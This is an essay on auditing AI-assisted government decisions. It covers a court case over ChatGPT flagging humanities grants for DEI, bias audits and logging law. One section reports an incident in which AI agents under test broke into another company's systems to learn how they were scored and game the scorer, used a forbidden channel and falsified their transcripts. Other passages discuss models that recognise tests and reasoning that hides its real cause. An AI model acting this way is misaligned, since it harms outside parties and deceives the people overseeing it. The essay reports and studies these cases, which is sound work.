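The better justification is that the plaintiffs had constitutional claims, and viewpoint discrimination, like the racial discrimination alleged in *Arlington Heights*, depends on the government's reason for acting. McMahon used this argument in February, when the government was still withholding 96 documents and claimed the deliberative process privilege for some of them. She quoted a 1998 appeals court ruling that the privilege "does not enter the picture at all" when a suit is directed at the government's intent. Her ruling was about documents, but the same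 reasoning supports questioning the people who wrote them.

This route is much easier for a challenger than the *Overton Park* exception, since it requires a claim about intent but no preliminary proof of bad faith. McMahon also described it rather broadly, writing that the plaintiffs' claims depended partly on whether the officials had used lawful criteria and "reasoned decisionmaking". Nearly every APA suit raises that question, so if it were enough to defeat the privilege, little of it would survive. Her ruling is easier to defend if limited to the free-speech claim, on which she had already found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed.

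McMahon also ordered the depositions before the missing documents arrived, and Chief Justice Roberts had criticized that sequence in the census case. In May she cited the census decision to support her order but did not discuss his criticism. Her finding that the government had not searched its files in good faith might have helped to satisfy *Overton Park*. But that finding concerned how the government had assembled the record, and it did not show that anyone had cancelled the grants in bad faith.

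The government's other main argument for withholding documents was that they contained confidential legal advice. Thirty-six of the 96 did not involve a lawyer. Others involved lawyers who worked for DOGE, and McMahon found no evidence that these lawyers represented the NEH. When one of them was shown a draft NEH press release, he or she asked whether the agency's own general counsel had seen it. McMahon ordered the government to hand over all 96 documents.

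### One question, 1,162 times

NEH staff had already reviewed the grants made since January 2021, when President Biden took office. They rated each one high, medium or low for its connection to DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology", which Trump's executive orders had told agencies to stop funding. They marked a grant "N/A" if they saw no connection. Wolfson sent the list of ratings to Fox and Cavanaugh on March 13.

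Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the rest of the prompt, in which Fox told ChatGPT to respond factually in less than 120 characters, begin with "Yes." or "No.", add a brief explanation, and not use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description".

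Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how the model understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

A test as loose as "relate at all" covers many projects. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of the oldest building in Albany, on the ground that it celebrated Dutch colonial architecture and culture. It also answered yes for a project to digitize recordings of Boston Pops concerts, because sharing cultural heritage promoted diversity, and for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which white attackers killed Black Americans, because the event had affected Black civil rights.

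The answers did not always match the recorded prompt. For a history of plastics in American cities, McMahon quotes an explanation that runs to nearly 180 characters, begins with the forbidden phrase "This description", and ends with the tag "#DEI", which the prompt does not request. The model may have failed to follow its instructions, or Fox may have worded some requests differently. McMahon describes the prompt as standardized and does not discuss the mismatch.

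The figures in the case are easy to misread, because they count different things:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,162 | Descriptions Fox gave to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants on his combined DEI list |
| Roughly 400 | Other Biden-era grants, which neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged |
| 1,477 | Grants DOGE put on its lists to cancel |
| About 40 | Biden-era grants that survived |

Press reports that 1,163 grants went through ChatGPT are probably one too high, because they seem to use the number of the spreadsheet's last row, and the descriptions start on row 2. Fox arrived at the 1,057 by merging ChatGPT's answers with the NEH staff's ratings. Where the staff had flagged a grant, he entered "Yes" and noted that the NEH had identified DEI involvement. McMahon describes this merger but later writes as if all 1,057 had come from the ChatGPT review. That overstates ChatGPT's part,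 though the total doesn't show by how much.

ChatGPT's answers may not have changed many outcomes. After the DEI list was ready, Fox and Cavanaugh also cancelled nearly all of the roughly 400 unflagged grants, so a "No" rarely saved a grant. Cavanaugh did testify that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list to keep, so a "Yes" had a clear effect. But about 97 percent of the grants ended, flagged or not, and most of those that ChatGPT flagged would probably have ended without it.

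### The decision of May 7, 2026

McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds in a 143-page opinion. She did not hold a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts.

The first was free speech. When the government pays private people to express their own ideas, as the NEH does, it cannot withdraw the money because it dislikes the viewpoint. McMahon held that DEI is a viewpoint and that the officials had cancelled grants because they thought the projects expressed it. Her holding covered even projects that had nothing to do with DEI, since the officials had acted on their perception. She found that the officials had committed a separate violation by treating grants as suspect because the Biden administration had awarded them. Cavanaugh had sent McDonald a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants" on the day they met. This second finding matters for the doubt about ChatGPT's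 effect because it meant the government could not defend the DEI cancellations by arguing that it would have ended the same grants anyway as Biden administration awards.

McMahon also found a violation of equal protection. Many of ChatGPT's explanations cited little more than the race, religion or sex of the people a project was about. She treated these as explicit classifications, which courts examine very strictly without requiring proof of a discriminatory motive.

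She also relied on a keyword search that Fox had run before he met the NEH's leaders, using terms such as "tribal", "immigrant" and "gay". This part of her reasoning seems weaker. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, Fox claimed that he had discarded the keyword list, although he emailed it to himself on the day he finished sending the letters. A judge who decides a case without a trial is supposed to draw reasonable inferences in favor of the losing side, and Fox's testimony was some evidence that the list had not determined the result.

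Her third ground was that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants. Congress had given the power over NEH funding to the chair, and McDonald had not made the decisions.

She did not rule on the APA claims. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had cast doubt on whether district courts could hear such claims about cancelled grants, and the plaintiffs could win without them. So the case does not settle whether a court limited to ordinary record-based review would have considered the same evidence.

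According to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), McMahon permanently barred the government from giving effect to the terminations. Her opinion does not bind judges in other cases, though they may find it persuasive.

### Whose classifications?

The government suggested that ChatGPT was to blame for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this argument and held that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, then adopted the answers as its reasons. The government could not identify any case in which Fox had read an explanation, disagreed with it and spared the grant. McMahon added that lawyers who file briefs with citations invented by an AI system do not escape punishment by blaming the software.

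This seems plainly right on the facts. An official who accepts a subordinate's recommendation without reading it is still responsible for the decision, and it would be odd if replacing the subordinate with a chatbot changed that. If it did, agencies could avoid constitutional limits by handing the objectionable step to a machine.

Other cases will be harder. Fox wrote the prompt himself and mostly agreed with the answers. When a lawyer asked why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, he replied, "It's focused on a singular race." Another agency might buy a system whose vendor wrote the instructions, tell it to ignore race, and not notice that it used race anyway. The agency would still be responsible for the decisions, but that alone would not prove it intended to discriminate. Under *Arlington Heights*, a challenger who cannot point to an explicit classification must prove a discriminatory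 purpose. McMahon did not have to decide whether a model's hidden criterion could count as an agency's purpose, because this criterion was written in the spreadsheet and Fox defended it under oath.

### What the spreadsheet, the emails and the witnesses added

The spreadsheet preserved the exact test, which memory probably would not have done. A witness might have recalled asking whether a grant promoted DEI, a much narrower question than whether it related to DEI at all. The spreadsheet also gave a separate explanation for each grant, so McMahon could check each explanation against the grant's description. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but its explanations appear word for word in his final list. He could not have reproduced hundreds of them from memory, and McDonald could not have supplied any because nobody had told him about ChatGPT.

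The court was somewhat lucky to have this evidence. It survived because Fox worked in a spreadsheet that held both the descriptions and the answers, not because the agency had a system for logging its use of AI.

Read alone, though, the prompt looks fairly innocent, since it asks for a factual answer and allows "No". Fox's testimony revealed its purpose, which was to find more grants to terminate among those the staff had cleared. The depositions also established several things that nobody had written down, including that Fox had not defined DEI and that he agreed with explanations based on race. A challenger with only the spreadsheet could have shown that the test was crude, but would have had more trouble showing what the officials wanted from it.

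Testimony also corrected a misleading email. On March 31, Fox wrote to McDonald, "We're getting pressure from the top on this", which suggests that the White House was pushing for the terminations. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had received no such pressure and had made the claim to hurry McDonald along.

The emails were better evidence of who had decided than the testimony was. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". But on April 1, he had asked Fox to spare grants that had no DEI component, and told him that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox then sent the letters, and McDonald testified that he had not typed his own name at the bottom. McMahon believed the emails, much as Judge Brown had believed the documents and the subordinates over Secretary Volpe. Before discovery, she had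 not thought the plaintiffs likely to prove that DOGE lacked authority, so this evidence changed the outcome of that claim.

### Inside the model

Nobody in the case needed to examine ChatGPT's internal computation. The plaintiffs had to prove why the government ended the grants, and the government had adopted the model's explanations as its own. The government's liability did not depend on whether those explanations reflected what had produced each "Yes".

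There is good reason to doubt that they did. Fox's prompt required the answer first and the explanation second, so the visible explanation had to fit an answer already given, much like a post hoc rationalization. The model may have written a chain of thought before either, but McMahon's account does not identify the version Fox used. When she writes that ChatGPT classified hundreds of grants "solely because" of race, sex or another protected trait, she is taking the explanations at face value. They are strong evidence of the reasons the government accepted, but much weaker evidence of what caused the model's answers.

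McMahon also thought it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them to please the user. That is possible, but the prompt did not reveal what Fox hoped to hear, and if he submitted each description in a fresh conversation, the model would not have seen the earlier requests. A simpler explanation is that almost any humanities project relates to diversity or inclusion in some way, so a model asked whether it relates "at all" will often answer yes. McMahon's ruling did not depend on why the model answered as it did.

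## Auditing AI decisions by their outputs and logs

An auditor often has less evidence than the judge in the humanities grants case, where Fox had written the test himself. If an agency gives a language model a claimant's file and tells it to apply the law, nobody has written down the criteria the model will use, and no official may have agreed to them. The auditor can still learn a lot without looking inside the model, by running it on chosen cases and reading the records of its past work.

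### Changing one fact and running the system again

In the most useful kind of output audit, the auditor copies a set of cases, changes one fact in each copy, runs the system on the originals and the copies, and compares the decisions. If the fact should not matter, the decisions should be the same, apart from random variation.

Researchers took this method from tests of human employers. For a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out fictitious résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that résumés with White-sounding names received more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. That result describes employers as a group, but it cannot show why a particular recruiter rejected a particular applicant, because a recruiter, unlike a model, cannot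 read the same résumé twice as if for the first time.

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 files from the hypothetical disability program and changes only the claimant's surname. The decision stays the same in 920 cases, changes from approval to denial in 60, and changes from denial to approval in 20. The new surnames reduce approvals by a net 40, or four percentage points.

Some of those 80 changes may be noise. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same file can produce different decisions on different runs. But if the surname made no difference, a change toward denial would be as likely as a change away from it, like heads and tails on a fair coin. Over 80 tosses, the expected gap between heads and tails is zero, and its standard error (the typical size of a gap that arises by chance) is the square root of 80, or about 8.9. The actual gap is 60 minus 20, or 40, which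 is about 4.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly once in 100,000 audits. This calculation is called McNemar's test. The 920 unchanged pairs show that the effect is small, but the test leaves them out because they contain no change in either direction.

In a case like *Arlington Heights*, a judge usually has to infer from minutes and testimony whether a village would have made the same decision without considering race. In an audit like this, the auditor can remove the fact from the input and see whether the decision changes.

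The answer is more reliable for the whole group than for one claimant. If the warehouse worker's file is among the 60, her surname may be why she was denied benefits, or her case may have been so close that a second run would have changed the decision even with the same surname. To help tell which, the auditor can run each version of her file a few hundred times and compare the approval rates.

Even then, the result does not show how the surname affected the decision. The model may have associated it with an ethnic group or with poverty, or it may have given less weight to the doctor's letter for a patient with that name. All of these would produce the same counts, but they need different fixes. Deleting the names might not help if the model can get the same information from the rest of the file. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites research on nine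 models which found that the prose of a résumé can reveal an applicant's demographic group even without identifying details. The audit also does not show that anyone at the agency or the vendor wanted this result.

### Two audits from 2026

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested how seven language models decided whether to interview job applicants (1,336 résumés), approve loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admit students (1,500 synthetic applications). Another language model suggested facts that might affect the decisions. For each fact, it wrote two versions of each file, one that emphasized the fact and one that removed or reversed it. The researchers compared the paired decisions with McNemar's test and required stronger evidence for each fact as the number of facts grew, because testing many facts will produce some apparent effects by luck.

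One change to the loan files was a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference that would occur by chance less than one time in a million. Arcuschin and colleagues reported hiring effects of similar size, between about 3 and 5 points, which mostly favored women and applicants with Black-sounding names. One model also favored applicants with better Spanish, which could be a good reason for some jobs. They use "bias" for any systematic effect, whether or not it is unfair.

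Their results call for some caution. About a third of the reported effects had 95 percent confidence intervals that included zero. The automatic editing also produced some odd applicants, including a Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, and a model might react to the odd combination rather than to the religion.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found almost no evidence of racial or gender bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The study sent the models 40,726 requests, using twelve profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency medical triage. Each profile appeared under forty names, chosen to signal a man or woman who was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. The models rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant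 after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.5 points in one direction to 0.2 in the other.

A result like this means little unless the audit could have detected a real bias. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. An audit of the rankings could therefore detect a large bias in triage but might miss a small one.

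The two audits do not necessarily contradict each other. They used different models. Vohra and Ravikiran turned off the models' written reasoning where they could and changed only names, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues sometimes changed pronouns or added explicit statements. The number of distinct files may also matter, because a slight preference changes a yes-or-no decision only when the file is already close to the cutoff. Some of 1,336 résumés will be that close, but possibly none of twelve profiles, however many names an auditor puts on them.

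### Versions, samples and models that recognize a test

An audit applies to the version of the system the auditor tested. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2026 study by Gao and colleagues in which the direction of bias reversed between older and newer models. An agency that renews its contract may get a new model under the old product name, and an audit of the old model will then be poor evidence about the new model's decisions.

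The way the auditor asks the question can also affect the results. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions on average, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect in the rankings. If an auditor always listed the White candidate first, she could mistake the effect of the order for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. When they reworded the instructions for some of the hiring tests, the ratings of Black and White applicants seemed to shift by 0.32 points relative to each other. They then noticed that the two groups had been assigned different applications. On the applications both groups shared, the shift was only 0.01.

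Changing exactly one fact is also hard. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name rarely indicates only one attribute. A new surname may change a claimant's apparent ethnicity, class and country of birth all at once. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts to compare different ways of signaling the same group. The signals' effects overlapped only partly, so the size and even the direction of the apparent bias depended on which signal the researchers chose.

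A harder problem is that models can often identify a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four copies of one profile, each with a name from a different racial group, and asked for a ranking. The models rated the copies as tied every time. When the researchers later showed the models the request and asked about its purpose, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time.

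The models may have noticed the test and hidden their preferences, or a tie may simply be the correct answer for four otherwise identical applications. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right. The models also tied every time when the four copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, and they called those requests fairness tests just as often.

The researchers therefore disguised the test by mixing stronger and weaker profiles in each group of four and balancing them across races, so that a preference would show up only over many rankings. The models now identified it as a fairness test just 2 percent of the time when they weren't given a list of answers. When they were given one, they picked "fairness test" for 70 percent of the disguised tests, but also for 74 percent of similar requests with no racial contrast, so the list probably suggested the answer.

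A human examiner who knew which file came from an inspector would also take more care with it. The auditor's best protection is to use files that look like ordinary work. The best source of those is the agency's own past cases, and she needs the logs to get them.

### Records of the whole process

An output audit measures how a system behaves when somebody tests it. To find out what happened to the warehouse worker's claim in March, the auditor needs records from March, including the exact input and the model version.

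Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, set out a plan for deciding which records to keep. They call a decision process reviewable if the people running it keep enough information for others to assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole. They based the idea on English administrative law, which has no general duty to give reasons and mostly examines whether officials followed a proper process. They divide automated decision-making into four stages, which would apply to the disability model roughly like this:

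| Stage | Steps | Records for the disability model |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, procurement | Why the agency wanted the model, what risks it considered, its contract with the vendor |
| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Where the training examples came from, test results, who approved them |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The instructions, the worker's file, the output, the model version, what staff did with the output |
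| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who checked the system, what they found, what the agency released |

This covers much more than the American administrative record. Suppose the agency bought the model because a manager wanted fewer approvals. The worker's file would look normal, and the evidence of the manager's motive would be in the commissioning records, if anyone had kept them. In the humanities grants case, the plaintiffs needed depositions to find out that Fox was looking for more grants to cancel.

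Cobbe and colleagues insist that organizations record what actually happens when staff use a system, since daily practice often differs from the manual. But they advise against recording everything, because huge logs are expensive to store, threaten people's privacy, and can overwhelm a reviewer with material she cannot use. The records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will read them.

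That advice is sensible, but it gives the organization under review a lot of influence over the evidence, as American agencies have when they compile their own records. Cobbe and colleagues recognize that somebody must be able to verify the records, but largely leave the methods to future research.

They also argue that a reviewer who doesn't understand how the model works can still check whether a decision rested on relevant factors, by looking at the factors its designers selected, the training data and the inputs. This argument is stronger for the systems common in 2021, many of which scored people on a list of factors that somebody had chosen. A language model that reads the worker's whole file has no such list. The reviewer can see from the log that the worker's surname was in the input, but she would have to test the model or examine its internal computation to find out whether the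 surname affected the decision.

### Logging and reasons in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically while they run. These include many systems that help decide who gets public benefits. The company that supplies a system and the organization that uses it must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

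These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Six months is short by the standards of litigation, and an agency that kept its logs only for that minimum period could easily have none left by the time a judge asked for them. In the humanities grants case, the government produced the first evidence of ChatGPT's role about nine months after it sent the termination letters. Judge Brown began his trial over the Memphis highway nearly two years after Secretary Volpe approved it.

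Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The explanation covers the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (quoted in Brandes 2026, *Record Sufficiency*). An agency could probably provide this without explaining what happened inside the model.

EU law already requires companies to give detailed reasons for content moderation decisions, which are often automated. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied generally since February 17, 2024, a company that hosts users' content must send the user a statement of reasons when it removes a post or suspends an account. The statement must give the facts the company relied on, disclose whether it used automated means, identify the legal or contractual rule, explain why the content falls under that rule, and tell the user how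 to challenge the decision. Online platforms also send a version of each statement to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion of them by November 2026.

Brandes, an independent researcher in Germany, examined 25 of these statements, each from a different platform. In 18 of them, no free-text field explained why the item fell under the rule, though the format has a field for that explanation. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", the French word for "empty". Another admitted that it had copied in a date to upload the statement. The sample is tiny, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked the grades. The public entries may also be less informative than the statements users received. Still, the examples show that a company can fill in a compulsory field without giving a reason.

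### Why a false record can pass every check

Brandes also tested how much a computer can verify about a record of a decision. He argues that such a record should be true and should let a reader explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. He had already designed a standard format for these records, with required sections for the claim, the evidence, the rule, the result and how to challenge the decision. A program called a schema validator checks whether a record follows the format.

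Brandes wrote three realistic records and made 164 altered copies, each with one deliberate defect. The validator rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. The accepted copies had an empty field, lacked information required for that type of decision, or contradicted themselves, for instance by citing evidence that the record did not list. He also stripped one record down as far as the format allowed, and the validator accepted it even though it contained no claim, rule or reasons.

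He chose the defects himself, so these numbers do not estimate how often validators miss problems in real records. He also wrote three more checks to catch the defects the validator had missed, and they caught all of them. A format with stricter requirements would solve much of this problem.

No format can guarantee that a record is true. Brandes took a true record of a two-to-one vote by reviewers on how to label an item in a dataset. He rewrote the dissenting vote as agreement, deleted the statement of doubt and described the decision as unanimous. The false record passed all four checks, and a careful reader would also have found it adequate. The checks only compare a record with the rules for records and its parts with each other, so a consistent lie passes. To catch it, somebody has to compare the record with evidence that the decision-maker did not write, such as the voting system's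 log.

American courts face the same limit. In the census case, Secretary Ross's memo and the Justice Department's letter supported each other, and the challengers exposed the pretext with emails that neither document mentioned.

By contrast, Brandes found that a truthful record can expose a bad decision. In another test record, a system had applied a rule about changes made after a medical trial began, although the change in question came before the trial's expected start. This record also passed the four checks. But the record contained both dates and the rule, so a reader could apply the rule again and find the mistake. Judges do this kind of review under *State Farm*, and it works only if the record is truthful.

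There is some evidence that people falsify such records. Brandes describes a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners about records kept for accountability. Most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organization thought the change was positive. But some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events in more favorable categories or falsified entries. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterward. The survey doesn't show how often this happens.

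### An investigation of motive from logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI had given these agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, which did not include attacking another company.

METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to find out why the agents did it. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and chain of thought. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged through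 a channel they were not supposed to have. About 1,200 agents used the channel, and about 700 joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents' main purpose in the attack was apparently to learn how the exercises were scored so that they could trick the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, reports that this was the most common reason in the agents' chains of thought. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular exercises and getting access to shared resources.

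OpenAI had at first given the simpler explanation that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The actions alone suggest this, but it doesn't explain why the agents continued once they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. Their written reasoning shows that they continued because they had read a research paper about the exercises and concluded that the scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its answer improperly. In fact, OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

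The log of actions could not have revealed this mistake. Judge Brown faced a similar problem in the Memphis case, where he concluded that Volpe had approved the road partly because Volpe doubted he had the power to change the route. In both cases, the investigator could understand the decision only by finding out what the decision-maker had believed.

The investigation also helped explain the behavior without relying on motive. Many of the exercises were impossible to solve by the permitted method, and METR thinks this drove the agents to look widely for ways to cheat. Its work did not cover how training had produced agents that would respond this way.

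OpenAI controlled much of the evidence. It set the dates under investigation, agreed the seven questions with METR and could remove non-public information from the report. It allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting choices.

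METR tested whether the record was complete, whereas an American court would have presumed that it was. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the channel. Agencies' records rarely get a test this good, though both sets of records here came from OpenAI.

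The agents had also falsified some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, an agent had written entries that disguised what it was doing. Every case METR found was a small, obvious trial, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. This is an example of Brandes's false record from a real investigation, and METR could only partly check for it by comparing the transcripts with the messages.

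Many of the transcripts were far too long for anyone to read in the time available. METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search them, and those agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators took a while to catch, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the incident had also been running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found no sign that the model lied in its analysis but was not confident that investigators would have noticed if it had.

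The best test of the investigators' conclusion would have been to give fresh agents the same exercises, truthfully tell half of them that nobody would check their transcripts, and compare how many in each group tried to learn about the scorer. The investigators could not run this test because about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, so METR could not query it.

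METR's conclusion about purpose therefore depends heavily on the chains of thought. Agents that tried to tamper with the record of their actions showed little interest in altering their written reasoning, and when they explained the tampering, they wrote about fooling the scorer, not human readers. This makes it less likely that the agents wrote their reasoning to mislead people. But reasoning that isn't meant to deceive can still leave out what produced the behavior.

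## Experiments on the reasons AI models write

A language model's chain of thought resembles an official's statement of reasons, since it goes through the evidence and arrives at a decision. METR relied on such text to explain why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Researchers can test whether this reasoning matches what produced the answer by adding something to the input that is likely to influence the model, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

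### Planting a reason

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer. She then asks the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favors C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. If the model's chain of thought then doesn't mention the professor, it omits the apparent cause of the answer.

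An auditor could do this with the hypothetical disability claim by adding a line to the worker's file stating that a colleague already plans to deny the claim. Suppose the model approves the claim without that line and denies it with the line, and both times its reasoning discusses only the scans. The scans were the same in both runs, so they cannot explain the difference. This test works like the surname audit, except that the auditor also compares the cause she found with the reasons the model wrote.

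The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues planted six types of hint in questions from two academic tests and gave the questions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent.

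Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also found that training models to reach correct answers made their reasoning only modestly more faithful before the improvement leveled off. When training made a model exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. These results cover two models from early 2025, and later models could behave differently.

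### Twelve more models

Young repeated the experiment with twelve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He ran them 41,832 times on 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer suggested by a written hint. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as dependent on the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size explained little of the difference.

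Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods sometimes gave very different results:

| What the hint claimed | Answers that followed it | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
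| A Stanford professor favored this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gave this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody had taken this answer from a private answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap between the two counts is largest in the professor's row. The word search counted any reference to an expert's opinion, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on it. The reasoning apparently almost always mentioned the professor but often presented the answer as the result of something else. A denial notice can likewise list the doctor's letter among the evidence without showing how much weight the examiner gave it. A mention may be enough for an auditor who wants to know which cases to investigate, but it does not establish why the model decided as it did.

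Models acknowledged the hints about rule-breaking most often. They less often acknowledged following an expert or trying to agree with an earlier answer. This is inconvenient for an agency, because its model is more likely to defer too readily to a consulting physician than to find a stolen answer key.

Some of the apparent omissions may be errors in the test. Almost any change to a prompt can affect a close decision, so a model may occasionally switch to the hinted answer for an unrelated reason. The model would then be right not to credit the hint, but Young's method would count its reasoning as unfaithful. He ran each question only once without a hint, which makes such cases hard to identify.

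The gap between Young's average and Chen's rates also doesn't show that models became much more honest in a year, because Young got a much higher rate than Chen even for the same model. He measured 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double Chen's figure. He thinks the likely reasons are that his hints were more explicit, his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the company running the model may have updated it. Comparisons within his own study are safer, and they give modest evidence of improvement in two families of models. The newer DeepSeek model scored 15 points higher than DeepSeek-R1, and the newer of two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 12 points higher than the older one.

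Planted hints are also rather artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes tests without them. For example, one can ask a model whether river A is longer than river B, and separately whether B is longer than A. If it answers yes to both and gives a different argument each time, at least one argument was probably made to fit the answer. Models trained to reason did better than others on these tests, but their reasoning still wasn't entirely faithful.

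### The notes and the notice

Young also ran a rough keyword count, which found the hints in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers shown to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

Young interprets this as systematic suppression, which seems too strong. He had asked the models to select one option, and a short answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't usually include an explanation of where it came from. Whatever the cause of the gap, an agency that kept its model's notices and deleted the chains of thought would lose most of the references to such influences.

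### Why a hard task may put the reasoning in the text

The evidence so far suggests that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable account of why it made a simple choice. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written reasoning should be more reliable for difficult tasks because of how most language models work.

Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer. Such a model produces each piece of text in a fixed number of computing steps, arranged in layers, and each layer uses results from the layers below it. A result from a high layer can go back to a low layer for more work only if the model writes it down. The written text then enters at the bottom layer when the model produces the next piece.

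Suppose a benefit formula requires forty calculations, each using the result of the one before, and the model can do only ten in a single pass through its layers. To finish, it has to write some intermediate results in its chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues compare this use to working memory. People can usually understand what models write in the chain of thought because models first learn from huge amounts of human writing.

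They call this the necessity of thinking out loud and distinguish it from a propensity to do so. A model may also write out its reasoning on an easy task, but it could have reached the answer without writing anything, so the text need not contain the real reason.

The necessity argument is weakest for the kind of hidden bias that a disability claimant would worry about most. A prejudice about a surname needs no long calculation, so it could change the worker's result without appearing in the text. Breaking into another company's systems, however, takes planning over many steps, so METR's reliance on the agents' reasoning is more defensible than it would be for a single yes-or-no decision.

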